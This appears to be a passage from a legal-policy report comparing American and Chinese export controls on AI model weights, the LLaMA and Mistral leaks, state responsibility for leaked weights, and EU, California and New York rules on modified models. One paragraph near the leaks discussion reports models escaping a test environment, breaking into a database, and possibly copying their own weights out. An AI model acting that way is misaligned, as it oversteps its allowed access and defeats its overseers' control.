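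The ordinary procedure is much slower and, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, has two steps. An exporter has to apply before substantive negotiations with a foreign customer, and officials have 30 business days to decide. After signing a contract, it applies again, and the ministry has another 15 business days. Officials can therefore take up to nine weeks in total, not counting the negotiations. A company selling weights privately to one foreign bank would face this procedure, but it would get an automatic licence if it published the same weights. The draft thus keeps a milder version of the incentive to publish that 4E091 created.

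The automatic licence applies only to restricted technologies. The draft would ban some exports outright, including certain AI systems that generate malicious code, but the public-domain exclusion covers those entries too. If someone unlawfully published a prohibited system, it is unclear whether the exclusion would then allow everyone else to share it. Leaked weights pose the same problem in American law. China's October 2025 rule on rare-earth technology made it punishable to disclose controlled technology to the public without permission (MOFCOM, 2025), but the ministry's answers on AI contain no equivalent.

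Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including exports already under way on that date, and they must do so until the revised catalogue takes effect. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses technology in China for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control together with its technology. The ministry may add other cases. 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists the information companies must provide, such as the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value.

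Under the draft's provision on foreign control, a company can export a model without moving a file. ChinaTalk connects the provision to Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the draft, officials could treat a similar purchase as an export and would not need their power to review investments.

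Publication doesn't clearly fit any of the listed cases, since a public release has no particular recipient and no price. ChinaTalk points out that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases. Companies seem to have understood it that way. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state-media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open-source releases and foreign licensing, all within a week of the announcement. The report suggests that registration has not blocked releases so far, though the source is a government outlet with an interest in showing this. Through registration, the ministry is also building a dated record of which weights leave China, which no treaty body has.

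### One model by five routes

Suppose that an American developer and a Chinese developer each have an unpublished model with three trillion parameters, that the American developer has received a letter like the one of 12 June, and that the Chinese draft has become law as written. The table compares five ways in which either model, or the use of it, might reach foreigners.

| Route | American letter | Chinese draft |
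|---|---|---|
| A foreign customer downloads the weights | licence | licence; automatic for an open release |
| A foreign customer uses the model through an API | licence | no licence |
| The developer hosts the model on a foreign cloud | licence | licence; automatic on the developer's own cloud |
| A foreign employee uses the model at home | licence | unclear |
| The developer keeps an encrypted backup abroad | probably no licence while the key stays at home | unclear |

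*Download.* Both governments would require a licence for a private delivery. The American rules treat publication oddly, because section 744.22(b) reaches only items subject to the export regulations, and published technology generally isn't. If Anthropic had posted Fable's weights on an open website, at least that ground for the letter would apparently not have applied. Now that 4E091 is gone, an American developer that has received no letter needs a licence only if some other rule applies, such as an embargo.

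*API access.* An API lets a customer's software send queries to a model that runs on the developer's machines. The Chinese ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, and it says that API calls, apps and web services do not move it. The ministry also excludes "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that the ministry has not defined the term, and that a compressed or distilled model on a foreign phone might or might not qualify. This exclusion seems inconsistent with the ministry's own test, since a version on a phone consists of weights that a foreigner physically holds.

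A developer that copies weights to a server abroad exports them under both regimes, even if it keeps full control of the server. The Chinese draft makes such exports easy when a company uses its own cloud, which the ministry considers relatively low in risk. The rules for rented machines are less clear. Z.ai, for example, offers its models through Amazon's cloud service, which runs in data centres owned and operated by the American company rather than by Z.ai.

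The June letter explicitly covered foreign employees, and Anthropic needed an exemption before its foreign staff could work with Mythos 5. The Chinese ministry's answers mention only transfers out of China, so they seem not to cover a Canadian engineer working in Hangzhou. By contrast, the ministry's 2025 rule on rare-earth technology also covered technology supplied to foreigners within China, including through employment, as Mondaq's *产品与技术监管"双管齐下"，中国稀土出口管制新规发布* (2025) explains. The ministry may have left such transfers out of the AI draft because Chinese laboratories need foreign staff, or because the catalogue rests on a different law.

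Suppose a company stores an encrypted backup of its model abroad. Section 734.18 of the American regulations has a general exclusion for unclassified technology stored abroad under end-to-end encryption, as long as the owner does not deliberately store it in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo. Handing over the key can count as an export. Lutnick's letter might have displaced this exclusion, but nothing in Mayer Brown's or Reddie's account suggests that it did. Under the Chinese test, the backup seems to count as an export because the file leaves China. But the company would not have to register under the three cases that the ministry has specified, because it has not sold, licensed or lost control of anything.

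The American treatment of backups makes technical sense. An encrypted file of 1.5 terabytes is useless without the key. But the key may be only 32 bytes long, short enough to send in a text message, and no limit on how fast data leaves a building would stop that. A treaty that exempted encrypted copies would have to make whoever holds the keys responsible for guarding the weights, and would still have to require records of where the copies are in case a key leaked.

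The two governments differ mostly because they want to prevent different things. ChinaTalk groups the entry on frontier models with controls that mainly protect intellectual property, and a foreign rival learns far less about a model's design from an API than from its weights. The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) finds the same pattern in the draft's biomedical entries, which would keep ownership of certain drug platforms in China but let companies use them to provide services. The ministry itself emphasizes safety, and Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes its spokesperson on attacks against infrastructure and on keeping AI under human control. Lutnick's department worried about what an attacker could do with a model's answers, and the location of the weights makes little difference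 to that risk.

A treaty could reasonably share both worries, but it shouldn't use one word for both transferring weights and providing access to a model. A transfer is permanent, and a licence beforehand is the last chance to stop it. Access lasts only as long as the provider allows, so duties to check customers, watch for misuse and suspend service on request would deal with most of the risk and be much less burdensome than a ban on foreign users. As Reddie points out, such duties turn companies into gatekeepers, a role that may conflict with their commercial interests.

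### Derivatives made abroad

Neither measure deals much with what foreigners make from a model once they have it. The American letters named two closed models, whose weights foreigners were not supposed to have. The note in 4E091 on foreign fine-tuned versions disappeared with the rest of the entry in November.

Foreign developers have already built a great deal on published Chinese models. According to an article in the National Law Review, Alibaba's Qwen family is the base of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and the current version of Singapore's SEA-LION both descend from Qwen. The article argues that any national model built on an American or Chinese base inherits the legal exposure of that base. This claim now looks too strong for Chinese export law, because the draft exempts technology in the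 public domain and the ministry has announced no control on what people abroad make from it.

Privately licensed weights are a harder case. Suppose a Chinese company obtains a licence and delivers a restricted model to a customer in Brazil, which fine-tunes it and sells the modified model to a company in Turkey. The technology left China when the model was delivered to Brazil, and the ministry's test does not obviously cover the later sale. Officials could make the original licence conditional on a promise not to resell, but they would struggle to enforce that promise against a Turkish buyer who never signed anything.

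China has tried to control products derived from its exports in another field, rare earths. Its October 2025 rules covered certain goods made abroad if Chinese materials made up at least 0.1% of their value, or if the maker had used certain Chinese technologies. Those rules are part of China's system for dual-use goods, and Akin notes that the technology catalogue is not part of that system. The value test would also work badly for models. A fine-tuned model gets nearly all its abilities from the original, so any threshold low enough to be useful would cover every derivative. There is also no agreed way to value the original's share of a model merged from several parents.

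The draft may be stricter on derivatives made in China. A small firm in Chengdu might fine-tune K3 for medical records and keep the resulting model, which still has 2.8 trillion parameters, private. Read literally, the draft would require the firm to get a licence before delivering those weights to a hospital in Jakarta, even though the hospital can already download K3 for free. 4E091 exempted lightly trained derivatives of published models for this reason. The firm could probably avoid needing a licence by training an adapter and sending only that, since the adapter would have far fewer than two trillion parameters and the hospital could combine it with its own copy of K3.

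The Chinese draft does not restrict API access, so a foreign competitor could put millions of questions to a controlled Chinese model and train its own model on the answers, without needing the weights or an export licence. While it lasted, the American shutdown closed that route too for Fable and Mythos.

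## Leaked weights: LLaMA, Mistral and the responsibility of states

A treaty that restricts transfers of weights will also have to deal with transfers that no developer or government approved. Meta lost control of a model this way in March 2023, as did the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither leak raised the question of whether a state is responsible for weights that leak from its territory. Courts have developed relevant rules of general international law in cases about sea mines, a pulp mill, genocide and the climate.

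### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence that forbade commercial use. A week later, on 3 March, somebody posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly, as CyberScoop reported. The link led to a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Together the four models had about 117 billion weights, or some 235 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Downloading that much takes a little over five hours at 100 megabits a second.

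Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies on 6 March, and on 20 March it filed a copyright notice against a GitHub repository containing a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. Both sites complied. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a notice in which the upload is called an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". Meta told Vice that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it stood by its way of releasing the model. The takedowns removed copies from companies that answer legal notices but did not affect the torrent. By 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released llama.cpp, free software that runs models like LLaMA on ordinary computers.

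Derivatives followed almost as fast. On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford described in *Alpaca* how they had turned the smallest LLaMA into a chatbot. They started from 175 human-written examples and had an OpenAI model generate 52,000 more instructions with answers, for less than 500 dollars. Fine-tuning on these took three hours on eight chips and cost less than 100 dollars. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89. The test was small and the judges had a stake in the result, as they partly conceded.

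Taori and colleagues do not mention the leak and may well have got the weights from Meta, so Alpaca isn't an example of what people did with stolen weights. But the group published its data and code, and anyone who had downloaded the torrent could then repeat the fine-tuning for about 100 dollars. The group considered Alpaca bound by LLaMA's non-commercial licence and asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights. The obligation passed from LLaMA to its derivative in this case because the group chose to honour the licence. Someone using the torrent had never applied to Meta and so had less reason to honour it.

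Stanford ran its public demo on machines it controlled. It took the demo down on 21 March because of hosting costs and weak content filters, but the source code stayed online, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

After the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that, given the "seemingly minimal protections", Meta should have known the model would spread widely (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers had received the weights and what Meta had done to stop them from passing the files on. A court would ask much the same questions about a state's duty of care.

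### The Mistral leak, January 2024

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a 70-billion-parameter model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it (VentureBeat, *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*). In users' early tests, it mostly matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model (The Decoder, *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*).

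Mistral barely tried to recall the model. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still up when VentureBeat published its article. By then another user had converted them to an unquantised format, which makes further training easier but can't restore the detail lost in rounding.

A treaty would have had trouble classifying miqu. The leaked file was a quantised copy of a model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2, which Meta had published. The American export entry exempted derivatives of published models when the extra training was small. Under a similar treaty rule, the duty to guard miqu would have depended on how much training Mistral added. Mensch also said that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a file came from, but he did not say whether it had led him to the employee. A watermark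 may help establish blame, but it does not stop people who download the file from using it.

Few confirmed cases have followed, Reuters reported in September 2026 in its coverage of Representative Ro Khanna's letters to the laboratories. Two other reports from 2026 describe different kinds of breach and do not mention weights. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that in March a default setting in Anthropic's content management system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that in September researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to reach private OpenAI code during security testing.

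### How well laboratories can guard weights

The small number of known thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) said that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states never became public.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including software flaws, stolen passwords, tampering with suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins, and gives evidence that attackers have used nearly all of them against real systems. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks apparently involved none of the harder methods. Meta and Mistral had given weights to outsiders, and in each case a recipient, or someone close to one, seems to have passed them on. RAND points out that good security in one place doesn't help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

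It also defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | professionals making a moderate effort | weights kept only on servers, all copies monitored |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | restricted interfaces, limits on who can reach the weights |
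| SL4 | standard operations by leading state-backed groups | hardware limits on output, encryption of weights while in use |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | storage on a completely isolated network |

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. Its experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

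There is little public evidence on which levels laboratories have reached since. In a later study of algorithmic insights, RAND wrote that the measures at lower levels resemble industry practice that most leading developers "might already be implementing", but this is a guess. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, published by Transformer in July 2026, calls the companies' cybersecurity "lacking, to put it mildly", but also gives no measurements. Anthropic's security standard of May 2025 was more informative, because it excluded state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company from its scope. A treaty could not rely on claims like these and would need inspectors to test the laboratories.

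### When a state answers for private conduct

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility. International courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states without their signature, though the articles themselves are not a treaty. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it, including a failure to act, breaches one of its international obligations.

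A state is responsible for the conduct of its ministries, armed forces and other organs, even when officials acting in that capacity disobey orders. It is responsible for the conduct of private people and companies only in special cases, such as when it directs or controls what they do or later adopts their conduct as its own. A licence, a subsidy or state ownership does not by itself make a company an organ of the state. If a private firm carelessly lets its model weights leak, its carelessness is therefore not normally attributed to the state. The state may still be responsible for failing to supervise the firm if it owed other states a duty to do so.

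Such duties usually require due diligence, meaning a state must make reasonable efforts to prevent harm but need not succeed. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. The Court refused to presume knowledge merely from Albania's control of the waters, but it let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, since a state that controls a territory also controls most of the proof. Foreign governments would have the same difficulty getting evidence about a leak from a closed data centre.

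Besides knowledge of a danger, the standard covers enforcement. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a factory on their shared river, the International Court of Justice held that due diligence requires suitable rules and also "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", including towards private operators. A law requiring SL3 security would therefore do little to meet the standard if nobody inspected the laboratories.

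A state's duty to prevent harm grows with its capacity to prevent it. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case of 2007, the Court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, because Serbia had unusual influence over the perpetrators and did not use it. Serbia could not excuse itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed anyway. In its advisory opinion on climate change of July 2025, the Court called for a stringent standard of diligence because of the scale of the threat. The standard depends on each state's capabilities and on current scientific knowledge, and the Court confirmed that a state can breach its duty by failing to regulate private emitters. By analogy, a state that hosts several leading laboratories would have to do more than one that hosts a single rented server.

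It is uncertain whether existing international law covers a leak of weights without a treaty. Albania knew about a specific danger in its waters, and the pulp mill threatened a particular river, whereas a leaked model might harm anyone or nobody. A treaty would establish that a duty exists and could define what it requires.

### Three leaks under a treaty

The treaty could impose a duty of result, which requires a state to keep every copy of a covered model inside declared sites, or a duty of conduct, which requires it to take all reasonable measures to keep them there. A careless state that lost a copy would breach either duty, so the choice matters mainly when a copy is stolen despite all reasonable measures. The state would then have breached a duty of result but not a duty of conduct.

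| Leak | Duty of result | Duty of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer at a state laboratory posts the weights | breach | probably a breach |
| A private firm under lax supervision loses them | breach | breach |
| Foreign agents steal them from a well-guarded firm | breach, unless excused | no breach by the victim's state |

*The state laboratory.* Suppose an engineer at a defence ministry copies a covered model and publishes it. If he acted in his official capacity, the publication is the state's own act even though he broke the rules, and good security elsewhere in the ministry is no defence. The government would reply that he acted as a private person, like a soldier who robs a bank while on leave. That argument is weaker if he used his official access to take the file. Even if it succeeds, the ministry is certainly an organ of the state and has to explain how one employee could get the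 weights out. RAND's SL3 measures are largely meant to stop such insiders.

In the case of the private firm, the licence requires SL3, but no inspector has visited for two years and the regulator has ignored a warning that a storage server is open to the internet. The leak itself is the firm's conduct, but under the reasoning in *Pulp Mills* the state has still breached a duty of conduct, because it had a rule and did not enforce it. The state could also be responsible for lax release rules. If its regulator let a company send a dangerous model to hundreds of outside researchers based on an application form, the state would find it hard to call a leak unforeseeable, because LLaMA leaked after a similar release.

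In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the International Court of Justice held that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event occurs. A state would therefore not breach a duty to prevent leaks until weights leaked. To establish a breach earlier, a drafter could add a separate duty to inspect each laboratory every year, which a state would breach by failing to inspect, even if no weights had leaked.

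If inspectors had confirmed that the firm met SL4, and another state's intelligence service then stole the weights in a top-priority operation, the firm's government would have met a duty of conduct. It would have breached a duty of result unless it could plead force majeure, an excuse for events beyond a state's control that make compliance materially impossible. A state that assumed the risk cannot use this excuse, and a government arguably assumed it by promising a perfect result when RAND's experts thought SL5 was out of reach.

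A state is responsible for a theft of weights if one of its own agencies carried it out, or if it directed the hackers who did. International law has no clear general ban on peacetime espionage, so the treaty should forbid states to acquire covered weights without authorisation. It would often be harder to prove who stole the weights than to prove that the theft was wrongful.

In July 2026, Transformer also raised the possibility that a model could escape from its test environment and copy its own weights to an outside server. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into a Hugging Face database, but it did not say that they had copied their weights. A model is neither a state organ nor a person whom a state can direct, so the articles give no obvious basis for attributing its behaviour to a government. The legal question would probably again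 be whether the laboratory and its regulator had taken reasonable precautions.

A duty of result is easier to enforce, since other states need to show only that the weights are outside the declared sites. But a government that reports a theft from one of its laboratories also admits a breach, which gives it a strong reason to keep quiet while other states could still prepare. Under a duty of conduct, the government can report a theft without admitting a breach, but it holds most of the evidence about its own precautions.

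A mixed rule seems better than either. Once a leak is proved, the state could be presumed careless unless it opens its inspection records and shows that the laboratory met the required security level. Promptly notifying the other members could count in its favour. The Court declined to shift the burden of proof in *Corfu Channel*, but treaty members are free to agree to do so. They would have to set the security level themselves and revise it often. RAND warns that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

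### Ending and repairing a breach

A state responsible for a breach must stop it if it is continuing and make full reparation for the injury. The International Law Commission's articles distinguish a continuing breach from a completed one whose effects last. Keeping a stolen model is a continuing breach, but posting a file on someone else's website is probably a completed one, even if the file keeps circulating.

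Under the articles, a state that breaches a duty to prevent an event remains in breach for as long as the event continues. If a treaty defined the event as the presence of covered weights outside declared sites, a single torrent could leave a state in a breach it had no way to end. A more workable treaty would define the event as the weights' escape and add a separate duty to take down files on servers within the state's jurisdiction, alongside the duties to report the leak and protect related weights.

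Reparation begins with restitution, which means restoring the situation that existed before the breach. A state that stole one copy and kept it on one server could delete it in front of inspectors, though they could not be sure that no other copies existed. Once the weights are published, restitution is materially impossible and the articles no longer require it. The remaining forms of reparation are satisfaction, such as an apology or a formal acknowledgement of the breach, and compensation for financial loss.

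Claims for compensation will often fail on causation. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the Court awarded no money for Serbia's failure to prevent the killings, because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that Serbian action would have averted them. A state injured through leaked weights would have more causal steps to prove. Suppose criminals fine-tune a leaked model and use it to shut down a hospital network in Kenya. Kenya would have to show that their model descended from the leaked one, that proper supervision would have prevented the leak, and that the criminals couldn't have done the same with another model. Alpaca suggests that it is foreseeable that a model will be modified cheaply within days, but this would support only part of Kenya's argument.

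The treaty could replace these general rules with its own. Members could agree on fixed payments for a leak caused by poor supervision, so claimants wouldn't have to prove individual losses. They could also require help in kind. The developer still has the model and can use it to find the software flaws that attackers would look for, then give the fixes to the states at risk. This may reduce the damage more than an apology would, though it wouldn't recall the leaked copies. A responsible state may also have to offer guarantees against repetition, and outside inspection of its other laboratories would be an obvious one to demand.

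### Resolution 1540

States already have a binding duty to secure some dangerous items. The United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, two months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to supplying nuclear technology to other countries. The resolution requires all states to prohibit terrorists and other non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for, secure and physically protect related materials, and maintain border and export controls.

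Much of this would also apply to weights. A similar resolution could require every government to keep a register of covered models on its territory, set security rules for whoever stores them, and punish unauthorised transfers. Binding every government would be valuable because a treaty binds only its members, and anyone can send a copy to a server in a country that never joined. Undeclared copies would still be missing from the register.

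The resolution requires "appropriate effective" security measures but lets each state decide what those are, which makes it a duty of conduct with a very loose standard. A committee of the Council reviews national reports and helps arrange assistance, but it has no inspectors of its own and does not rule on breaches. Many governments have struggled to pass the required laws. A version for weights would at least need minimum security levels that depend on how dangerous the model is.

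Resolution 1540 may briefly have covered some model weights. It defines related materials to include technology on national control lists that could be used to develop or produce the weapons it covers. The weights of the largest closed models were on such a list for the 22 months that 4E091 was in force, and a lawyer could have argued that the definition included the weights of a model able to help design a biological weapon. The argument would be a strained one because the drafters were thinking of equipment and blueprints, and it lost its main American support when the entry was removed.

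A new resolution would need the consent of the United States and China, which host most of the leading laboratories and can each veto it. They could accept it more easily if, like Resolution 1540, it aimed to keep dangerous items from non-state actors and did not restrict their own arsenals.

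## When a modified model becomes a new regulated model: the European Union, California and New York

When someone trains another developer's model further, a law on models must specify who is responsible for the result. The American export entry 4E091 set its limit for lightly trained derivatives of published models at 10% or 25% of the original's training (accounts differ). The European Union's limit is higher and serves a different purpose. Its AI Act of 2024 regulates companies that put models on the European market, so the limit helps determine when a company that alters someone else's model takes on a developer's duties. Legislators in California and New York have tried other approaches.

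### The one-third rule

The AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Every provider must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a label that applies by default to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, which supervises these providers, counts theft of the weights as a serious incident.

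The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a test for when changing a model makes someone its provider, which the EU AI Act doesn't specify. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a difference.

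Modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute should estimate it. If they can't, a fixed limit replaces the ratio. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) when the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other models. The lower limit is based on 10^23 because the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds that figure.

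The Commission chose a ratio because larger models need more computation to learn from the same data. By a common approximation, training P parameters on D tokens takes 6PD operations. If somebody then trains all P parameters on d more tokens, the ratio of new to original computation is 6Pd / 6PD, or d/D. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore exceeds the rule's one-third threshold when the modifier uses more than a third as much data as the original developer did. Model size cancels out, so the rule doesn't discourage work on small models.

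A modifier above the limit has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. This helps less if the original model has systemic risk, because the modified model then counts as having systemic risk too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. The safety duties are hard to confine to the added training, since an evaluation tests the whole model.

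Few companies are likely to reach the limit. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". Below the limit, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law-firm guide, a company that sells a product built on a modified model is the provider only of an AI system, and the original provider keeps the duties for the model. The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they do not bind the Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret it.

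The rule appears not to have changed in 2026. In May the European Commission's page for the guidelines still had the July 2025 version. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, became applicable on 27 July, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the treatment of modifiers among the package's effects. The AI Office has also answered questions about modified models. According to the summary in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a modifier's duties relate to the level of modification and to the modifier's operational control over the resulting model.

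### One model, one lifecycle

The Commission treats changes by the original provider differently. It considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to include anything the provider or its contractors later do to the model. A company that doubled its model's training would therefore still have one model. It would have to update the documentation and keep assessing systemic risk, but it would not have to start the compliance process again.

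The Commission first planned to count a provider's large modifications of its own models as distinct models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the preliminary guidelines set the threshold at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. An H100 chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach that in about 2,100 hours, at a cost of about 4,000 dollars if an hour costs 2 dollars. Under this rule, a leading developer would have created new models almost continuously. In the final guidelines, the Commission says it uses a broad notion of a model because it is difficult to draw lines between models when providers distil, quantise and merge them during development.

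As a result, the same weights can count as an old model or a new one depending on who did the last part of the training. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may help identify the modifier, for instance when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API and the developer keeps the weights. A treaty that copied this approach would need a rule for affiliated companies. Otherwise a laboratory could give an unfinished model to a nominally independent firm, which could do the last 30% of the training without becoming responsible for the result.

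### A worked example

Suppose an original model has 500 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It has systemic risk by default. Firm A trains the original model on another 1.3 trillion tokens, which adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP and costs about 5.6 million dollars at the chip speed and price above. Firm B trains the original model on another 4 trillion tokens, which adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and costs about 17 million dollars.

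| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP added | 4 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Share of the original's training | 13% | 40% |
| Original's compute known (limit 10^25) | not a provider | provider |
| Original's compute unknown and impossible to estimate (limit 3.3 × 10^24) | provider | provider |

A's position depends on whether it knows how much compute was used to train the original model. If it doesn't, a fixed limit applies instead of the ratio. The fixed limit is usually stricter, because models with systemic risk have usually had more than 10^25 FLOP of training, so modifiers have a reason to ask the original developer for the figure. B has to notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission decides.

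Even B's case, at 40%, is not entirely clear, because the European Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 3 × 10^25 may have used anything from 2.1 × 10^25 to 3.9 × 10^25. A third of that is between 0.7 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25, so B's 1.2 × 10^25 could be more or less than a third.

The Commission also doesn't explain how to count compute added by successive modifiers. If two unrelated firms in turn each added 9 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 3 × 10^25, the final model would have had 60% more training compute than the original, though neither firm would have added a third of the original's compute. The one-third test leaves another gap for models just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A firm that adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24 stays under a third, but brings the total to 1.05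 × 10^25. The result is a model with systemic risk under the Commission's own counting method, yet the firm doesn't become a new provider under the one-third test.

### Three American techniques

California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047) in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above 100 million dollars, along with their "derivatives". Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies with post-training modifications other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Copies combined with other software also counted, as Inside Global Tech notes, so the bill would have covered many AI agents built around an unchanged model.

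The original developer's duties extended to these derivatives. The bill's ban on unsafe release applied to making a derivative available as well as the model itself. Fine-tuning beyond the limit produced a new covered model, and its maker, rather than the original developer, had a developer's duties for it. A summary in the National Law Review also includes a minimum cost of 10 million dollars for the fine-tuning, which is not in the California Assembly's committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill.

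An earlier draft of SB 1047, quoted in thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, also used a ratio, under which a model stopped being a derivative once someone fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the original's compute. The later limit of 3 × 10^25 operations is 30% of the training compute of the smallest covered model, close to the European third, but only 3% for a model trained with 10^27 operations. A fixed limit thus becomes stricter, relative to the original, as models grow. Its advantage is that it tracks the modifier's resources. At the prices above, that much compute costs about $42 million, and a firm that can pay this can probably also afford a safety assessment.

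SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has no separate category for derivatives. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company therefore can't avoid the threshold by training in stages. If it pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and adds 2.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model. The company must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but the statute sets no numerical threshold for substantial modification.

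SB 53 is less clear about those who modify a model someone else developed. Read alone, its counting rule would make every fine-tuned copy of a frontier model another frontier model. But the statute counts someone as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough computation to meet the threshold. The more natural reading is that a small firm fine-tuning a frontier model doesn't have to count the original developer's computation as its own.

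New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above 100 million dollars, and also models made from them by "knowledge distillation" if the computing cost more than 5 million dollars. It therefore covered some models because of their parent, whereas the European Commission leaves the compute used to train the parent out of a distilled model's total. The New York duties applied only to companies that had spent over 100 million dollars on training frontier models, so a start-up that spent 6 million dollars on distilling someone else's model would have had none. The distillation clause would mainly have affected the smaller models that big laboratories distil from their own large ones.

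Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The final act kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and the focus on the largest developers, but it identifies them by revenue instead of spending on compute. Because the amendments rewrote the definitions, the distillation clause in the June version is useful as an example of drafting but not a reliable guide to the law in force.

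### Who answers for the modified version

The American thresholds are ten times the European one, so this comparison uses a larger original model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. An unrelated firm then trains it further, by three different amounts, and the table shows who would have duties for each modified version. "Neither" means that nobody has duties for the modified version, although the original developer still has them for the original.

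| Rule | 10^22 added | 4 × 10^25 added | 1.2 × 10^26 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | original provider | original provider | modifier |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | original developer | modifier | modifier |
| SB 53 | neither | probably neither | modifier |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | neither | neither | probably the modifier |

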